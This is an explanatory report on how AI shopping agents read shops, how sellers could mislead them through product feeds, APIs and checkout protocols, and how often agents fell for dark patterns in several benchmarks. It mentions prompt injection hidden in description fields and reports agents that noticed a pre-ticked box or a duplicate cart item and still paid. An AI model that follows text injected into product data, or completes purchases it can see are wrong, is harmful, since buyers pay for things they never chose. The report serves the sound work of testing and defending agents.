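# Structured product data and agent interfaces as a remedy for deception in AI shopping

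## How shopping agents read shops, and what could mislead them

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches for, compares or buys products on a person's behalf. A buyer might ask one to find the best-reviewed water bottle under $30 and order it. Many agents use the same online shops as people do, reading pages that merchants built to sell to humans. Others request product data directly from the shop's computers. This tends to be faster and cheaper, and it also seems to protect buyers from deceptive page design, since an agent that never sees a flashing countdown or a pre-ticked box cannot fall for either. Whether buyers would be any safer depends on how else sellers could mislead the agent.

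Browsing agents are those that work through ordinary pages, by reading, clicking and filling in forms. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The agent observes the page and puts what it observed into a prompt, along with the buyer's goal and some standing instructions. A large language model returns the next action, such as a click, a scroll or some typing, and software that controls the browser carries it out. The loop repeats on the resulting page until the model judges the task complete. Nearly everything the agent knows about the shop comes from these observations, so their form matters a good deal.

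### What reaches the agent

The most general form of input is a screenshot. *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide for web developers by Kulikowski and More, explains that a model able to interpret images picks out the search bar, price and buttons, and can judge what is important from the colour, size and closeness of elements. Designers use the same cues to direct people's attention. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents across desktop, phone and web software, relies on screenshots alone for its main results because not every application exposes clean structured data about its interface. The commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI tested in *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) used only screenshots, while the open-source agent Browser Use also read elements from the page's code.

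That code is mostly HTML, the markup language of web pages. It shows how elements nest, so an agent can assume that a "Buy now" button inside a product's container belongs to that product. HTML is also very long, but browsers maintain a shorter version, called the accessibility tree, for screen readers and other assistive technology. Each entry gives an element's role, label, description and focus state. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), one form field that needed more than 100 lines of HTML takes up only a few lines in the tree. Chrome for Developers, in *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready*, calls the tree agents' "primary data model". But plenty of sites label their elements poorly, so many agents read the tree together with a screenshot.

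Each form exposes some tricks and hides others. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) changed a button's link so that it led to a different page or site. The screenshot did not change, but the accessibility tree showed the new address. Visual tricks appear in the screenshot but not in the tree, which leaves out styling. A huge green button and the faint grey link beside it become two entries with roughly equal prominence.

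An agent can also get a shop's product information without opening its web pages. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated electronics shops and let agents reach them in several ways. One group of agents never visited the shops and instead searched text that a search engine had crawled from them beforehand, with markup and menus removed. Other agents sent requests to each shop's server through an API (application programming interface), a set of requests that one program can make of another, such as "search" or "add to cart". The server replied with structured data, which is information in named fields with set formats that a program can read without interpreting a page. A product feed holds similar records, but the merchant sends the whole file in advance to a search or shopping service, which answers the agent from its own copy.

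Many agents now reach APIs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications find and call tools offered by outside services. A shop can run an MCP server with a search tool and a checkout tool. The model chooses a tool by its name and description, fills in the arguments and gets data back. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the standard's main software kits across all uses.

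Convenience alone would push developers this way. Steiner and colleagues scored agents on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when an agent misses right answers or adds wrong ones. Averaged over four language models, the browsing agents scored 0.67 and the others between 0.75 and 0.77. The browsing agents took an average of 291 seconds per task, compared with 50 to 62 seconds for the others, and processed far more text. The tasks involved no planted deception, so the gap reflects only competence at shopping.

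### Dark patterns, persuasion and deception

A dark pattern is an interface design that leads users to choices they did not intend or that go against their interests. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term. Researchers and regulators then produced many overlapping lists of dark patterns, so Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, merged ten of these lists into one catalogue of more than sixty types. They classify a design by its effect on the user's ability to choose, regardless of the designer's intent. In a 2024 review cited by Ersoy and colleagues, consumer-protection agencies found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the sites and apps they examined. Eight types matter most for shopping.

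| Pattern | What the shopper meets | What carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Preselection | A box for an extra, such as insurance, that comes already ticked | A default setting |
| Hidden fees | A full price that appears only late in the purchase | The order of the steps |
| Items added to the basket | A product or donation the shopper never chose | The contents of the cart |
| False scarcity | "Only 2 left" when the shelves are full, or a deadline that resets | A claim |
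| Fake reviews | Invented or biased endorsements | A claim |
| Shaming language | A refusal button that reads "No thanks, I like paying more" | The wording of a choice |
| Visual emphasis | A large, bright button for the option the seller prefers | Layout |
| Obstruction | Extra steps or missing details that make it hard to compare or decline | Effort |

Structured product data leaves out visual tricks such as bright buttons, but it can still contain fake reviews, because most product records have fields for numbers and text.

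Not every pattern in the table deceives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A true remark can deceive by implying a falsehood, and on some accounts silence can deceive too. But a lie deceives only if someone believes it. A resetting countdown deceives the buyer who thinks the price is about to rise. The shaming button makes refusal uncomfortable without changing the buyer's beliefs about the product. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the same encyclopedia, treats trickery and pressure as rival accounts of manipulation, which it places between rational persuasion and coercion.

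Ordinary sales talk is harder to classify. Praise such as "superb sound" or emphasis such as a large photograph can change which product an agent picks without anyone believing anything false. Yet the encyclopedia lists exaggerating an option's advantages as a manipulative tactic, and even accurate advertising can manipulate through its choice of facts. For agents, the line between persuasion and deception should therefore be fairly strict. If adding the word "premium" raises a product's selection rate, the share of trials in which an agent picks it, that is persuasion. Deception requires more, such as the agent treating a 20-hour battery as a 40-hour one or reporting the longer figure to the buyer.

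The traditional definition of deception seems to require that the deceived party have beliefs, and it is disputed whether a language model has any. This matters little in shopping, because the agent buys for a person. When an agent acts on a false claim, the buyer gets something other than what they asked for, and usually believes otherwise until the parcel arrives. Intent is harder to judge, because a merchant's software might send "in stock" for every item without anyone checking. The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, which the encyclopedia also discusses, requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim, so it would cover a merchant who set this up on purpose with no idea whether the shelves were full. On many accounts, an honest data error would count as misleading rather than deceiving, though the buyer is worse off either way.

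### The same headphones as a page and as a record

In an invented example, a shop sells wireless headphones for $79. The page shows that price beside a crossed-out $129, a rating of 4.8 from 2,310 reviews and the note "Only 3 left". A countdown at the top restarts whenever the page reloads. Further down, a box for a two-year protection plan at $12.99 is already ticked, and the shop adds a $6.50 handling fee at the last step of checkout. A human or agent who presses the big button at every stage pays $98.49, about a quarter more than the listed price.

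As a short structured record, the offer might look like this:

```
id:            HP-204
title:         Wireless over-ear headphones, black
price:         79.00 USD
former_price:  129.00 USD
availability:  in_stock
quantity:      3
rating:        4.8
review_count:  2310
description:   Studio-grade sound that professionals trust.
               Up to 40 hours on one charge. Selling fast.
```

The record removes much of the pressure, because it has no field for a countdown and no button to enlarge. An agent that sends an "add to cart" request for HP-204 asks for only that product, with no pre-ticked box to add another. But this depends on how the shop built its API. If the API includes the protection plan unless the agent declines it, the plan is still preselected.

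The record still contains the former price, the rating and the stock count, all unchanged, and it now includes scarcity twice, as a number and as "Selling fast". An agent cannot tell from the record alone whether anybody ever paid $129, how many pairs are in the warehouse, who wrote the reviews or how long the battery lasts. Gray and colleagues list the inflated former price as a separate dark pattern, which they call reference pricing, and a shop can easily put such a price in a data field.

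The record omits the handling fee because it has no field for it, though it states nothing false about the fee. An agent that compares this offer with a rival's at $82 including all fees will therefore choose the more expensive pair, and will detect the fee only if the checkout reply lists it.

In one respect the page was more informative, because an agent could have reloaded it and seen the countdown restart. Some contradictions are still visible in a checkout reply. Shi and colleagues wrote safety rules that require agents to confirm, before paying, that the cart holds only what the user requested and that the total matches the items, shipping and taxes less any discounts. This should be easier with a checkout reply, which lists each amount separately. The check catches a total that does not add up, but it cannot detect that a listed former price was never charged.

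### Where deception could go

Suppose the same sellers offer the same goods, with the same wish to sell them, and only the interface changes. Would buyers whose agents read structured data end up less often with a product, price or terms they would have refused had they known the facts? They might, if most deception depends on layout and sequence. Or sellers might adapt, in three obvious ways.

False field values in the product data could mislead a shopping agent. Software can easily check that a price is a number with a currency, or that availability uses one of the permitted words. Checking that either is true takes evidence from outside the record, such as a stock system, a sales history or a report from a customer who received the parcel.

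Free-text fields, which hold prose written by the seller, can also mislead agents. The 4,421 offers in the shops that Steiner and colleagues used came from structured labels on real websites, and the median description was 573 characters long, or roughly a hundred words. These fields can contain sales language, just as a web page can. They can also contain a prompt injection, which is text that an AI reads as content but treats as an instruction. Tools have descriptions too, and under the MCP specification, developers should treat descriptions of what a tool does as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

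Of the things that could mislead an agent, ranking is the hardest to see. When an agent asks for wireless headphones, someone else's software chooses which products to list and in what order. In the API versions of the Steiner shops, each shop's own server ran the search. A shop or platform that runs the search could put its highest-margin product first without including anything false in any record, and the buyer would be deceived if the agent took first place to mean best match. A web page may show a badge such as "Sponsored", but data includes that label only if the format has a field for it and the sender fills it in.

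No single kind of evidence shows whether structured data protects shopping agents from deception. The specifications for feeds and checkout show what sellers can and must state, but not how many state it truthfully. Experiments on shop pages measure how often agents fall for planted deceptive patterns. Guo and colleagues injected patterns into 55 live websites for realism, whereas Ersoy and colleagues built their own sites because live ones vary between runs and cloned ones often lose working parts such as search. Neither design shows how the same agent would perform with structured data. An experiment that offers the same shop in both forms comes closest to answering the question, provided it includes someone trying to deceive the agent.

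Tests of wording inside product records can isolate the effect of a phrase or a false claim, but a laboratory seller faces no rivals, refund demands or regulator. The histories of web markup, price-comparison sites and airline reservation systems involve real money and years of sellers adapting to the rules, but the readers were people or much simpler programs than AI shopping agents. Existing AI shopping services show current practice only as far as their operators disclose it. Consumer law shows what a seller risks by lying, though how much that risk deters sellers depends on who checks their claims.

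## What feeds and checkout protocols let a seller say

A merchant who wants to reach shopping agents through structured data has to fit each offer into a format somebody else designed. OpenAI publishes one for product feeds, which merchants use to list goods in ChatGPT. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe also wrote the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a set of requests that an AI service uses to open a checkout on a merchant's server and pay. ACP was first released on 29 September 2025, according to its *Changelog* (2025). In January 2026, Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers product search as well as checkout. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) names Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart as collaborators. WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, works differently. A shop's page registers tools such as "search" or "update cart" with the browser, and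 an agent in that browser calls them instead of clicking.

The specifications show what a seller can and must tell an agent, and which values the receiving software should reject. They can't show how many merchants tell the truth. They also change quickly. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Announcements* (2026) list four releases between January and August. OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce*, a merchant guide to ACP, still describes the September 2025 version. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* links to files dated April 2026, so some details of ACP may have changed since then.

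### The product feed

OpenAI's *Product feed schema* asks for one row per item on sale, with eleven required fields. These include the title, description, price and availability, but shipping, returns and ratings are optional. The headphones from the earlier example, on sale at $79 with a crossed-out price of $129, might look like this, leaving out links and identifiers:

```
title:         Wireless over-ear headphones, black
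description:   Studio-grade sound that professionals trust.
               Up to 40 hours on one charge. Selling fast.
price:         129.00 USD
sale_price:    79.00 USD
availability:  in_stock
star_rating:   4.80
review_count:  2310
```

Here `price` is the regular price and `sale_price` is what the buyer pays now. The merchant fills in both, along with every other field that matters to a buyer.

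| Information | Required? | Format rule | What the seller need not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Yes | A positive amount with a currency; a sale price must be lower than the regular one | That anyone ever paid the regular price |
| Stock | Yes | One of five words, including `unknown` | That the item is on the shelf |
| Shipping | No | Zero or more; a blank means unknown, not free | That the checkout will charge the same |
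| Returns | No | Yes or no, a number of days and a link to the policy | That the shop honours those terms |
| Rating | No | A number from 0 to 5 | That buyers wrote the reviews |
| Review count | No | A whole number covering the same reviews as the rating | That the reviews exist |
| Description | Yes | Plain text, ideally under 5,000 characters | That any claim in it is true |
| Questions and answers | No field | None | Not applicable |

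The schema has no way to check these values against evidence from outside the feed. OpenAI also warns merchants that, at upload, it may not reject every value that breaks the format rules. According to OpenAI's *Get Started*, the company accepts feeds only from approved partners, holds merchants responsible for what their feeds contain, and may remove products or ban sellers that break its rules, which prohibit deceptive practices. These penalties deter lying only if someone notices it, and any audit of a feed happens outside the schema. Merchants also have a reason to exaggerate, because OpenAI tells them that attributes such as reviews improve their ranking.

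A seller could also mislead buyers by leaving a field blank. If the shipping price or return information is missing, the agent should treat it as unknown, but a missing condition may count as `new`. OpenAI tells merchants always to mark used and refurbished goods, yet a seller who skips the field could have a used phone appear as new without stating anything false. Most deceptive omissions help the seller less than this, since an agent that sees "unknown" can at least ask.

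OpenAI's feed used to hold more information. Lengow, which manages product feeds for merchants, lists stock quantity, taxes and fees, delivery estimates and raw reviews among the fields OpenAI removed. The marketing agency iPullRank also found a field for questions and answers in an earlier version. The removals probably have mixed effects on deception. A seller can no longer enter a false stock quantity, but can still write "only 3 left" in the description. With raw reviews gone, an agent has less seller-supplied text to misread, but it also can't check them for signs of fakery. An honest shop with a $6.50 handling fee has also lost the obvious place to declare it.

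The feed used to include two fields that relied on merchants' own reporting, a popularity score and a return rate for each product. In commercetools' *performance and compliance*, a guide for shops that use its software, merchants calculate both figures themselves. They could base popularity on sales or simply reuse the average review rating. Neither field appears in the current schema.

A seller can even roughly reproduce a countdown timer with structured data. Dates in the feed itself don't start or end a sale, so the merchant has to send a new price when a sale ends. Merchants send promotions separately, through an API, and OpenAI's guide requires each one to have a start time and an end time. Merchants can overwrite a promotion they have already sent. A shop could therefore postpone the deadline every evening, much as a page restarts its timer on reload, and an agent would notice only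 if it had saved the old deadline.

### Search results and the cart

Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a merchant's own server can answer an agent's product search. The agent sends a query such as "wireless headphones", perhaps with a category or price limit, and receives a list of products. The standard reply described in *Catalog Search Capability* has no field for why one product comes before another or whether somebody paid for its position. A merchant could add this information in a message or a custom field, but an agent can't count on finding it.

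The request can also reveal a lot about the buyer. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Catalog Capability* includes an optional field for the buyer's intent, and one of its examples is "looking for a gift under $50". This should help an honest shop find something suitable, but it also lets a less honest one tailor its offers to the buyer's budget. This risk is mostly absent from an ordinary page with a search box, because human shoppers rarely state their limit before seeing the products.

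Each product in the reply has a title, a description, a price range and at least one variant, such as a colour or size. The description can use HTML or Markdown, a simple markup for headings and bold text. The seller can add an average rating, a review count and a list price for the page to cross out. There is also a suggested message code for limited availability, which a seller could use to claim false scarcity. Nothing in the catalogue binds the merchant, because the Universal Commerce Protocol makes only the checkout authoritative.

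Next the agent fills a cart, which WebMCP lets it do with tools instead of clicks. Shopify's *WebMCP tools* describes the set that the company provides on its standard storefronts for agents in Chromium-based browsers such as Chrome. The set includes one tool that adds, changes or removes items and another that empties the cart. If a request is ambiguous, the first tool returns options and leaves the cart unchanged, a protection that an agent doesn't get when it clicks on the wrong product.

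WebMCP tools replace an agent's clicks, but they still run inside the shop's live page, in the tab the buyer is looking at. Some themes open a side panel whenever the cart changes, including when an agent changes it. If that panel advertises a protection plan, the buyer sees the ad, and an agent that also takes screenshots might see it too.

With the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) and ACP, the agent sends the merchant a list of items and the merchant sends back its version of the order. UCP's *Checkout Capability* forbids either side from converting a quantity silently. If a shop that sells by the kilogram receives an order for 2.75 pounds of fasteners, it can convert the amount to 1.25 kilograms, but it must show the change and include a warning. It can also refuse and ask the agent to order again.

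The checkout rules have no equivalent for a whole line that the buyer never requested. A merchant could add a protection plan to the headphones order, perhaps nested beneath the headphones, and its reply would still be valid. A flat ban on added lines would also block honest ones, such as a free gift or a bottle deposit. But the cart check that Shi and colleagues wrote for agents would catch the protection plan. An agent can compare the requested items with the returned cart much more easily than it can spot a ticked box halfway down a page, though someone has to program it to do so.

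Sellers can also still set defaults. ACP requires merchants to return all the delivery options with their prices, and lets them mark one as selected. In a sample exchange in OpenAI's guide, the shop selects standard delivery at $1, for a total of $4.30. Express delivery costs $5 and would raise the total to $8.30. The guide describes the cheapest option as the default in this example, but it states no general rule that merchants must choose it, so a shop could select express delivery for everyone. The agent would see both prices in the same reply and could switch with one request, but a buyer whose agent accepted the default would pay $4 more.

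### Totals, consent and payment

A seller must show the full price before the buyer pays, but does not have to show it before the buyer chooses a product. Neither OpenAI's feed nor the catalogue in the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) has to include every charge. A draft of UCP's *Checkout Capability* recommends but does not require (SHOULD, not MUST) that prices and titles in feeds match those at checkout. Even at checkout, the first total can be incomplete, because a merchant usually needs an address to work out delivery and tax.

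From then on the rules are fairly demanding. UCP requires exactly one subtotal and one grand total in the merchant's reply, with any fee as a positive amount on its own line. The headphones might come back like this, before delivery and tax:

```
Items
  Wireless over-ear headphones    79.00
  Two-year protection plan        12.99

Totals
  Subtotal                        91.99
  Fee (Handling)                   6.50
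  Total                           98.49
```

UCP lets the company running the agent check that the lines add up to the total. If they don't, the agent must not complete the purchase by itself. These lines do add up, even though the buyer asked for headphones at $79 and is about to pay $98.49.

Arithmetic checks also help only where software enforces them. ACP defines a line's subtotal as its base amount minus any discount, but a sample reply in OpenAI's own guide has a base amount of 300, no discount and a subtotal of 0. This is presumably a documentation error, and the grand total is correct, but agents should expect similar inconsistencies from real shops.

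The merchant mostly decides how the total looks on screen. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, the company running the agent must display every main line in the order the merchant sets, and may not filter, merge or reinterpret any of them. This prevents an AI service from hiding a fee, but it also means the merchant writes the labels. In one of the specification's examples, a single line reads "Fees" and $5.49. Listed underneath are a service fee of $3.99 and a recycling fee of $1.50, which the AI service should show but may leave out. The display rule doesn't seem to stop an agent from adding a remark in the conversation, such as "this shop charges $6.50 that wasn't in the listing". The companies that build agents will decide whether they do this.

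Under the draft Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) rules, an agent may fill the cart and select an address, but it must then hand over to a "trusted and deterministic UI", meaning an ordinary program screen where the buyer reviews and places the order. Services that support signed payment mandates are exempt. In ACP, the buyer clicks "Buy" inside ChatGPT. Both designs keep the language model from misstating the price at the last moment, but they help less with anything the buyer came to believe earlier. A buyer who reads "$98.49" on the final screen can object to the fee, but the screen doesn't show that the battery lasts 20 hours instead of the 40 the buyer expected.

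ACP's strongest protection comes at payment. OpenAI arranges a payment token instead of giving the merchant a card number. The token works once, for one merchant and one checkout, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time. OpenAI sets the maximum from what the user has selected to buy. If the buyer agreed to $98.49, the merchant can't use the token to take $110 or to charge again next month. This limits the damage from hidden fees and unwanted subscriptions, but it doesn't prevent charges already in the total the buyer approved, such as the protection plan and handling fee.

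The checkout tools do little after an order is placed. ACP's cancel request applies only to the checkout session, and a merchant's server should refuse it once the purchase is complete. UCP treats a completed checkout as unchangeable. Under ACP, the merchant handles refunds and sends the buyer a link to the order. On Shopify stores, the WebMCP tool for orders only takes the shopper to the order history page. A shopper may therefore have to visit the merchant's site to undo a purchase made with a few structured requests.

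### When the buyer returns to the merchant's page

A UCP checkout can also move to that site before the buyer has paid. The merchant's server gives each checkout a status, and `requires_escalation` means the buyer must continue elsewhere. The server's reply includes a link that the agent's side must use. Shopify tells developers to send the buyer to the merchant's storefront in this case, and it also documents a way to load the merchant's checkout in a window within the agent's app.

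There are sensible reasons to send a buyer to the merchant's own checkout, and the draft Universal Commerce Protocol gives the examples of choosing a delivery slot and verifying an order over $500. An AI service must also send the buyer there if it can't display a required safety notice properly. The merchant has to attach a message explaining what it needs, but the rules don't limit how often it can require a visit. Handa and Gupta presented the embedded checkout to retailers as a way to keep a "fully customized checkout experience". A merchant can use that customisation to bring back pre-ticked boxes and oversized buttons just before payment.

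An agent may not be able to determine in advance which shops will let it complete a purchase. A developer who posted *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform* on Shopify's forum had a valid request refused, with an instruction to finish on the storefront. UCP merchants publish profiles listing what their servers support, and the developer compared several of them. They looked the same, and none seemed to indicate whether an agent could complete the purchase. One developer's experience with several merchants doesn't show how common these refusals are, but it does show that a list of capabilities can leave out information an agent badly needs.

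### The argument from typed fields

The case for structured interfaces is still strong. TinyFish, which sells web-agent technology and so has an interest in the answer, makes it well in an essay about a subscription page. The page has a large blue button for keeping the subscription and a small grey one for cancelling. Both work, but their appearance steers the user. If the service has to offer an agent the same choice as a list of available actions, that difference disappears, because an action in a list has no colour or font size. A typed field, which accepts only a certain kind of value, also removes insulting button text such as "No thanks, I don't like saving money", because an agent refuses the offer by sending only the value "false".

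Many dark patterns work because backing out is tiresome. A person who has typed in an address and card number may accept a $6.50 fee rather than start again at another shop. An agent can ask ten shops for their totals and abandon nine of them without that reluctance. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) makes this practical by letting an agent open a checkout without payment details to get a quote. Hidden fees would then lose most of their effect, because the agent could compare $85.50 for these headphones with $82 at a rival before recommending either.

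Removing an item is equally easy. When an agent updates a UCP checkout, its request replaces the previous contents, so it can remove the protection plan by sending the list without it. The shop can't make one item harder to leave out than another, as it could by hiding a checkbox on a web page. If the shop puts the plan back every time, the exchange leaves a clear record that a buyer or regulator could use.

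TinyFish makes a similar point about cancellation. If a service doesn't offer a cancel action, the gap is "explicit and auditable", unlike a link buried in a settings menu. TinyFish also concedes that services could offer the action but require many steps first, or withhold information without buyers ever knowing. So the claim is that structured interfaces remove manipulation of how choices look and make it easier to check which choices exist.

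The claim about appearance mostly holds up. A seller can still choose the main picture and put a favoured variant first, but these choices give it much less influence than a page full of competing buttons would. A more important exception is that UCP lets merchants attach a warning to a product or an order, and the agent's side must display its text to the buyer. If the merchant marks the warning as a disclosure, the agent's side must also place it next to the item, show any accompanying image and keep it from being dismissed.

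UCP's designers intended disclosures for allergens, safety notices and similar warnings. But the codes that identify a warning are open-ended, and the merchant writes the text. A merchant could label "Only 3 left, order today" a disclosure. Although the shaming button is gone, the merchant could still shame buyers by using a disclosure to ask whether they really want to leave a $79 purchase unprotected. This would go against the rule's purpose, and a service might well drop a merchant that tried it. Still, the format would accept the message, and the protocol would give it more prominence than ordinary text.

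Free text causes the same trouble, and a 5,000-character description can hold roughly 800 words. OpenAI asks for a "factual product description", but the field accepts any text. A seller cannot use a yes/no parameter to shame a buyer, but none of these formats consists only of such parameters. A shopping agent could ignore descriptions and rely on typed fields, but it would lose details that buyers care about. The feed has standard fields for weight and material but none for battery life, so the seller has to make the 40-hour claim in prose.

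### Where each dark pattern ends up

The specifications don't group their fields by dark pattern, so the following table is an interpretation of what they permit. It covers the eight patterns introduced earlier, plus the inflated former price.

| Dark pattern | What happens to it | Where it could appear in structured data |
|---|---|---|
| Visual emphasis | Mostly disappears | The main image, the order of variants, or a UCP disclosure |
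| Shaming language | Disappears as a button | The text of a warning or message |
| False scarcity | Survives as a value | A description, a limited-availability message or a promotion's end time |
| Fake reviews | Survive as a value | The rating and review count |
| Inflated former price | Survives as a value | The regular price or list price |
| Hidden fees | Survive as a step | A fee line that first appears at checkout |
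| Preselection | Survives as a step | The delivery option that the merchant selects |
| Items added to the basket | Survive as a step | An extra line in the merchant's reply |
| Obstruction | Survives by omission | A missing cancel request, blank return terms or a forced visit to the merchant's page |

Structured data should help most against the patterns that remain as steps in the checkout. An added item, an expensive default and a late fee all appear in the merchant's reply as separate amounts or choices, so an agent can object to them without any evidence from outside the exchange. However, a fee that appears after the agent has recommended a shop can still distort the choice, unless the agent collects full quotes before recommending one.

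False values are harder to deal with. OpenAI's current feed contains no reviews, so an agent that doubts a 4.8 rating can't check it there. The agent can follow the product link and read the page, but that exposes it to countdown timers again. Stock levels and former prices present the same problem. Because these fields make claims easier to compare between shops, they favour whichever shop is most willing to lie.

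Whether missing data counts as an omission depends on who decides what a complete record contains. Handa and Gupta explain that merchants choose which UCP capabilities to support, and that order management is optional. A shop might leave it out to trap customers, or just because nobody has built it yet. An agent can't tell which, so the absence is less informative than TinyFish suggests. The developer on Shopify's forum had the same problem with the identical merchant profiles.

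Some agents might also buy without reading renewal terms if a seller put them in an optional extension. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Extensions* page allows sellers to add fields for features such as loyalty schemes and subscriptions, and allows agents to ignore any extension they don't support and still complete the purchase. The payment token works only once, so the seller couldn't use it for a later charge, but there could still be a dispute over whether the buyer had signed up.

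The example of airline fees in TinyFish's essay suggests that mandatory disclosure would close such gaps. The US Department of Transportation tried to make airlines disclose their fees upfront in a comparable format, and airlines sued to stop it. TinyFish puts the cost of surprise fees to passengers at an estimated $543 million a year, and takes the lawsuit as a sign that structured disclosure threatens profitable practices. That seems right, but the airlines were fighting a requirement, and they would have had little reason to sue over an optional field they could leave blank.

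## How agents fare on ordinary shop pages

Switching to structured feeds and APIs would help buyers little if agents already ignored most tricks on shop pages. Several research teams have measured how often dark patterns work on agents. The rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the pattern, the agent and what the researchers counted.

### How often dark patterns work

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found some of the highest rates of agents being steered by dark patterns. It tested agents on 700 tasks, such as buying a bouquet of flowers for under $30. AI models generated the websites for 600 of the tasks, and the other 100 used saved copies of real pages. On the generated sites, dark patterns steered four agents with a basic setup in 71–79% of attempts and two ready-made agents in 60% and 68%, compared with 31% for people. With the patterns removed, every agent completed nearly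 all of the same tasks, so the patterns were responsible. The saved pages gave similar results, at 55–71% for agents and 33% for people.

Guo and colleagues found that AI agents fell for dark patterns about as often as people did. They ran 313 tasks on live websites into which they had injected dark patterns. Most of the 29 human participants thought the patterns belonged to the original sites. The people fell for 32.5% of the patterns and the five agents for 32–38%. The participants were mostly young, well educated and regular online shoppers, so other people might have done worse.

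Ersoy and colleagues tested six agents on four of their own websites, including a shop, with one dark pattern at a time. The agents fell for the pattern 41% of the time on average, with rates from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. Agent-E's rate was low mostly because it was bad at the tasks. In two-thirds of its runs, it avoided the pattern but failed the task. The researchers watched 50 recordings of such failures by the weaker agents, and in most of them the agent got stuck or gave up before the pattern could work. No agent both finished the task and avoided the pattern in more than 22% of runs.

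Shi and colleagues tested five agents on 45 shopping tasks with seven deceptive patterns. In some runs the researchers added an unrequested item to the cart, and in others they raised the total by 20%. When the only safeguard was a warning that websites may be untrustworthy, every agent that reached these changes missed them every time. The agents differed much more in how they handled promotional pop-ups. GPT-5.1 never clicked on one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in 62% of runs.

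| Experiment | Where the patterns appeared | Agents misled | People misled | Runs that never reached the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues | Generated sites | 60–79% | 31% | Counted as not misled |
| Guo and colleagues | Live sites, with patterns injected | 32–38% | 32.5% | Left out |
| Ersoy and colleagues | Purpose-built sites | 12–72% | Not tested | Counted as not misled |
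| Shi and colleagues | A simulated shop | 0–100%, depending on the pattern | Not tested | Left out |

### Why the rates differ

The same model can do much worse in one test than in another. GPT-5 fell for 71% of the deceptive patterns on the generated sites in Cuvin and colleagues' tests, but only 32% in Guo and colleagues' tests. The artificial sites are probably not the main reason, since agents did nearly as badly on the saved copies of real pages. The software around the model may explain some of the gap. Guo's team ran GPT-5 in Browser Use, and the agent that did best in Cuvin's tests also used Browser Use, with a different model.

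The wording of the tasks probably matters more. One of Cuvin's tasks was to buy "the best Air Fryer", and a pop-up said that Air Fryer B would soon be gone forever. An agent with no other definition of "best" might reasonably treat this as relevant information. Guo's tasks often named the exact item, and the trick was usually to offer an extra, such as a free trial. An agent can more easily refuse an extra nobody requested than decide which of two air fryers is better. This would explain why false signs of popularity misled Cuvin's agents 60–94% of the time and Guo's only about 7%.

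The overall averages also depend on which patterns the researchers included and how they defined failure. Guo's team counted shoppers as misled if they never clicked a link that read "See extra fee of the product". Some of them might have accepted the fee if they had seen it, so this measures whether shoppers looked and is only weak evidence of whether the fee changed the purchase.

### What the tricks depend on

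Guo's results for individual patterns are more useful here than the averages. The grouping by what each trick depends on is an interpretation.

| Pattern | Depends mainly on | Agents avoided it | People avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual emphasis | Appearance | 95–100% | 100% |
| Pop-up ad | Appearance | 66–100% | 86% |
| Ad disguised as part of the page | Appearance | 45–84% | 60% |
| Shaming language | Wording | 83–97% | 85% |
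| Fake popularity or reviews | Wording | 93–94% | 91% |
| False claim that a step is required | Wording | 83–92% | 92% |
| Confusing wording, such as a double negative | Wording | 34–52% | 47% |
| Preselection | A default | 13–37% | 44% |
| Hidden information | Missing information | 8–15% | 18% |

Agents already resist oversized buttons and emotional pressure fairly well, so removing the shop page would eliminate many tricks that don't work very well on them. Agents do much worse with pre-ticked boxes and fees shown only behind a link, and the feeds and checkout protocols described earlier still leave room for defaults and late fees.

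Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found much the same split. They built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern, and recorded whether six agents avoided it. All six avoided visual emphasis, urgency, shaming and fake popularity. But none unticked a preselected box for sharing personal information. Four left it ticked, and two commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic stopped to ask the user.

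Agents often noticed a trick and still fell for it. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw that a box was already ticked and left it ticked. On another site, it noticed a duplicate item in the cart and paid anyway. The same could easily happen with an API, because an agent that reads `protection_plan: true` in a reply still has to reject the plan.

Human supervision helped with the ticked box. When Tang's 22 participants did the tasks themselves, 33% of those who encountered the box avoided the trick, compared with 80% of those who watched a recording of OpenAI's agent and could stop it. But some viewers looked only at the product the agent had picked. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." A buyer who approves a purchase on a final payment screen sees even less of what the agent rejected.

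### Reading the code as well as the picture

Some of these agents read a page's code, so their results give a rough idea of how more structured input might affect performance. In Guo's tests, Browser Use agents, which read code along with screenshots, avoided pop-up ads 93–100% of the time. Agents that saw only screenshots avoided them 66% of the time, probably because the designers had made the close buttons hard to see. The screenshot-only agents did better with disguised ads, avoiding them 84% of the time, compared with 45–69% for Browser Use. In some cases Browser Use had picked up the fake button but not the small "Advertisement" label above it.

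None of these differences between agents on a single pattern was statistically significant, so they are only suggestive. Still, a product feed without a "Sponsored" label could mislead an agent in the same way.

Ersoy and colleagues tested three agents with and without images. Adding images made two of them more likely to fall for dark patterns and one less likely. But relying on code alone, without images, led an agent to click a "donate now" button that lay behind several open pop-ups, where a person couldn't have reached it.

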